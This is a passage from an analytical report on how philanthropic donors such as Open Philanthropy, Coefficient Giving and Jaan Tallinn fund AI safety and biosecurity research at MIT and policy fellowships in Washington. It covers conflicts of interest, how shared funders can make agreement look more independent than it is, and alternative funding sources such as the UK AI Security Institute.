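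Kevin Esvelt's awards narrowed from three broad subjects to biosecurity and then mainly to early detection, which is the clearest sign that donors influenced research topics. SecureBio dropped its research on germicidal light when it could not afford a clinical study, while work that donors wanted went ahead. But researchers kept a good deal of freedom, as with Esvelt's Lyme disease project and Stephen Casper's papers on deepfakes. Donors mostly seem to have added topics to these laboratories rather than removed them, although a project that nobody funded would leave little trace.

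No public evidence shows that a donor made an MIT researcher change a finding. The best evidence of independence is that SecureBio criticised GPT-5.5's safeguards while the OpenAI Foundation was considering a grant to SecureBio.

That record is encouraging but incomplete, because outsiders see only published work. A researcher may soften a sentence in the hope of a grant renewal without noticing. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 study of an open-weight model, and the study's conclusions went well beyond its evidence. The researchers may have believed those conclusions, and a funder doesn't need to pressure people who already hold the view it favors.

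A donor's choice of whom to fund can distort a field even when everyone is honest. Suppose 100 researchers are qualified to study a certain risk and 30 of them consider it serious. A donor funds 20 researchers, 15 of whom come from those 30. If they all publish what they believe, 75% of the funded work will treat the risk as serious, compared with 30% of the qualified researchers. The 30 might be right, and a donor has good reason to fund people who find a problem important enough to work on. But a reader who takes the papers as a survey of expert opinion will greatly overestimate how many experts consider the risk serious.

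### Research and policy money from the same donors

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding people who advised the US government on AI, as well as research on AI's dangers. Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, placed them there. Three senators helping to lead work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

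Think tanks received much more than fellows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of Horizon fellows, but gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. CSET, Georgetown University's technology think tank, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. That $97 million is 3.5 times all of Open Philanthropy's known direct awards to MIT for work on catastrophic risk.

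Critics told Politico that this money was drawing attention away from harms AI already causes. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed to problems with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would protect the companies already in the lead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, warned that Congress has a short attention span for technology and might act only once.

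Some of the criticism concerned the funders' financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. At the time of the article, an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board that oversees congressional ethics inquiries, wanted full disclosure of who was paying the fellows.

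Fortune (2023) repeated Politico's account within days and described the influence as covert. Conservative writers later took up the same theme. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on Horizon's links to the movement and its $2.9 million in seed money. "Covert" seems too strong, since Politico found many fellows on Horizon's website. Skaggs's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a senator who meets a Horizon fellow may not know which donor funds the programme.

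Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no equity, and that the official on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, giving smaller developers an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

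Levine's point about regulation is only partly convincing, because a rule that applies only to the largest models spares small developers today but makes it more expensive for them to catch up. Still, the suspicion that Moskovitz wanted to profit from regulation does not fit the timing well, since Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety work four years before he invested in Anthropic. His transfer of the stake to his charity in 2025 further weakens that suspicion. The charity still has a financial interest, because a more valuable Anthropic could mean more money for the causes he supports.

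The grantees mostly defended their independence. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while valuing "ideological diversity". RAND said strict rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasise present harms. The Center for a New American Security, another grantee, said it took no institutional positions on policy.

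Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had worked on AI in the Biden White House, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He said Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Several people on both sides of the dispute told Politico that such programmes meet a real need, because Washington has few permanent staff who understand the technology.

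These replies mostly address the charge that donors dictate conclusions. They do much less to address the risk that policymakers will mistake agreement among people with the same funder for independent agreement. Suppose a Senate aide puts the odds that a certain danger is serious at 1 to 4. She then hears a warning from a university researcher, a think tank and a colleague on a fellowship, each of whom would be twice as likely to give it if the danger were serious than if it were not. If they reached their views separately, she should double her odds three times, which gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. If all three are repeating the same study, she should double her odds only once, which gives 2 to 4, or 1 to 2.

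In a small example of this overlap, Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both MIT's FutureTech and Georgetown's CSET, which worked together to classify AI governance documents. The classification may be sound, and researchers working on the same problem have good reasons to cooperate. But the involvement of both universities provides less independent confirmation than readers might assume.

Like Open Philanthropy, Tallinn is a donor on both sides. In 2025 he supported SecureBio and SecureDNA, and in the same round he supported a technology policy centre at RAND with about $1.0 million and the Centre for the Governance of AI with $756,000, most of it as a matching pledge. An aide who checked only for Open Philanthropy's name would miss this connection. Researchers and fellows could make the check much easier by naming their main funders whenever they brief officials.

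### How large are the sums, and who else could pay?

Open Philanthropy's direct awards to MIT averaged about $4 million a year from 2019 to 2025. MIT spends well over $500 million a year on campus research, so the awards were less than 1% of the total. The university as a whole does not depend on this donor, but individual groups can, because a professor whose grant ends has no claim on the rest of MIT's research money.

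Federal money has become a less reliable fallback, particularly in biology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled many grants in 2025. Congress restored much of the funding in early 2026, but at one point that year the NIH had issued only about 2,300 new grants, half as many as a year earlier, according to an analysis in Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*. The drop was partly due to a decision to give fewer, larger grants that run for more years. A government spokesperson blamed delays on the federal shutdown and congressional Democrats, and said timelines had returned to normal.

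Sean Eddy's computational biology laboratory at Harvard lost almost all of its dozen-plus members after the NIH terminated his funding in 2025, even though scientists around the world use his software. None of the MIT groups has publicly suffered a similar loss, but his case shows that a laboratory can depend as heavily on a government as on a billionaire.

Alignment researchers have a newer source of public money in Britain, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that of more than 800 applicants from 42 countries in the first round, 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. Because fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, a group that loses a private donor cannot count on this programme to replace the lost money.

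In one of the winning projects, the MIT economist Stephen Morris, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and others are using the economics of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. Among other things, they want to know how a system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its users, and what happens when its designers choose what it should remember or forget. Hadfield-Menell's group works on closely related questions, so the programme is a plausible alternative for his students, but it would be much less suitable for sewage sequencing or a student club.

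British grants are exposed to the AI industry's influence too. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. Government staff and outside reviewers choose the projects, which puts some distance between the companies and the researchers. Schmidt Sciences, which already supports Hadfield-Menell, also funds the programme, so a grant would not bring him an entirely new set of donors.

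The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger alternative. It promised at least $1 billion in grants over a year, though the promise also covers disease research, economic opportunity and community programmes. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) traces the foundation's new resources to OpenAI's restructuring in autumn 2025. A group that evaluates AI companies could use this money to rely less on its current donors, but it would then depend on a foundation tied to an AI company.

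Coefficient Giving's spending is growing faster than most alternative sources of funding. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 when it published the figures. It has also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious AI safety organisations.

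Some of this money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, with a growing share from these other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This makes the funder less dependent on one couple, but it helps grantees less, because the same staff still advise on which groups should receive the money.

Coefficient Giving has no known renewals of the two MIT groups' expired awards, but its growth in funding makes a shortage of money an unlikely reason. The $3.6 million gift to FutureTech in 2025 equalled about 1% of that year's AI safety commitments, and the $264,000 gift to Esvelt's laboratory was 0.4% of the biosecurity total. Coefficient Giving may have replaced the awards without publishing the grants, or it may now prefer independent organisations such as SecureBio. In February 2025, SecureBio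 received 13 times as much for sewage monitoring as the gift to Esvelt's laboratory.
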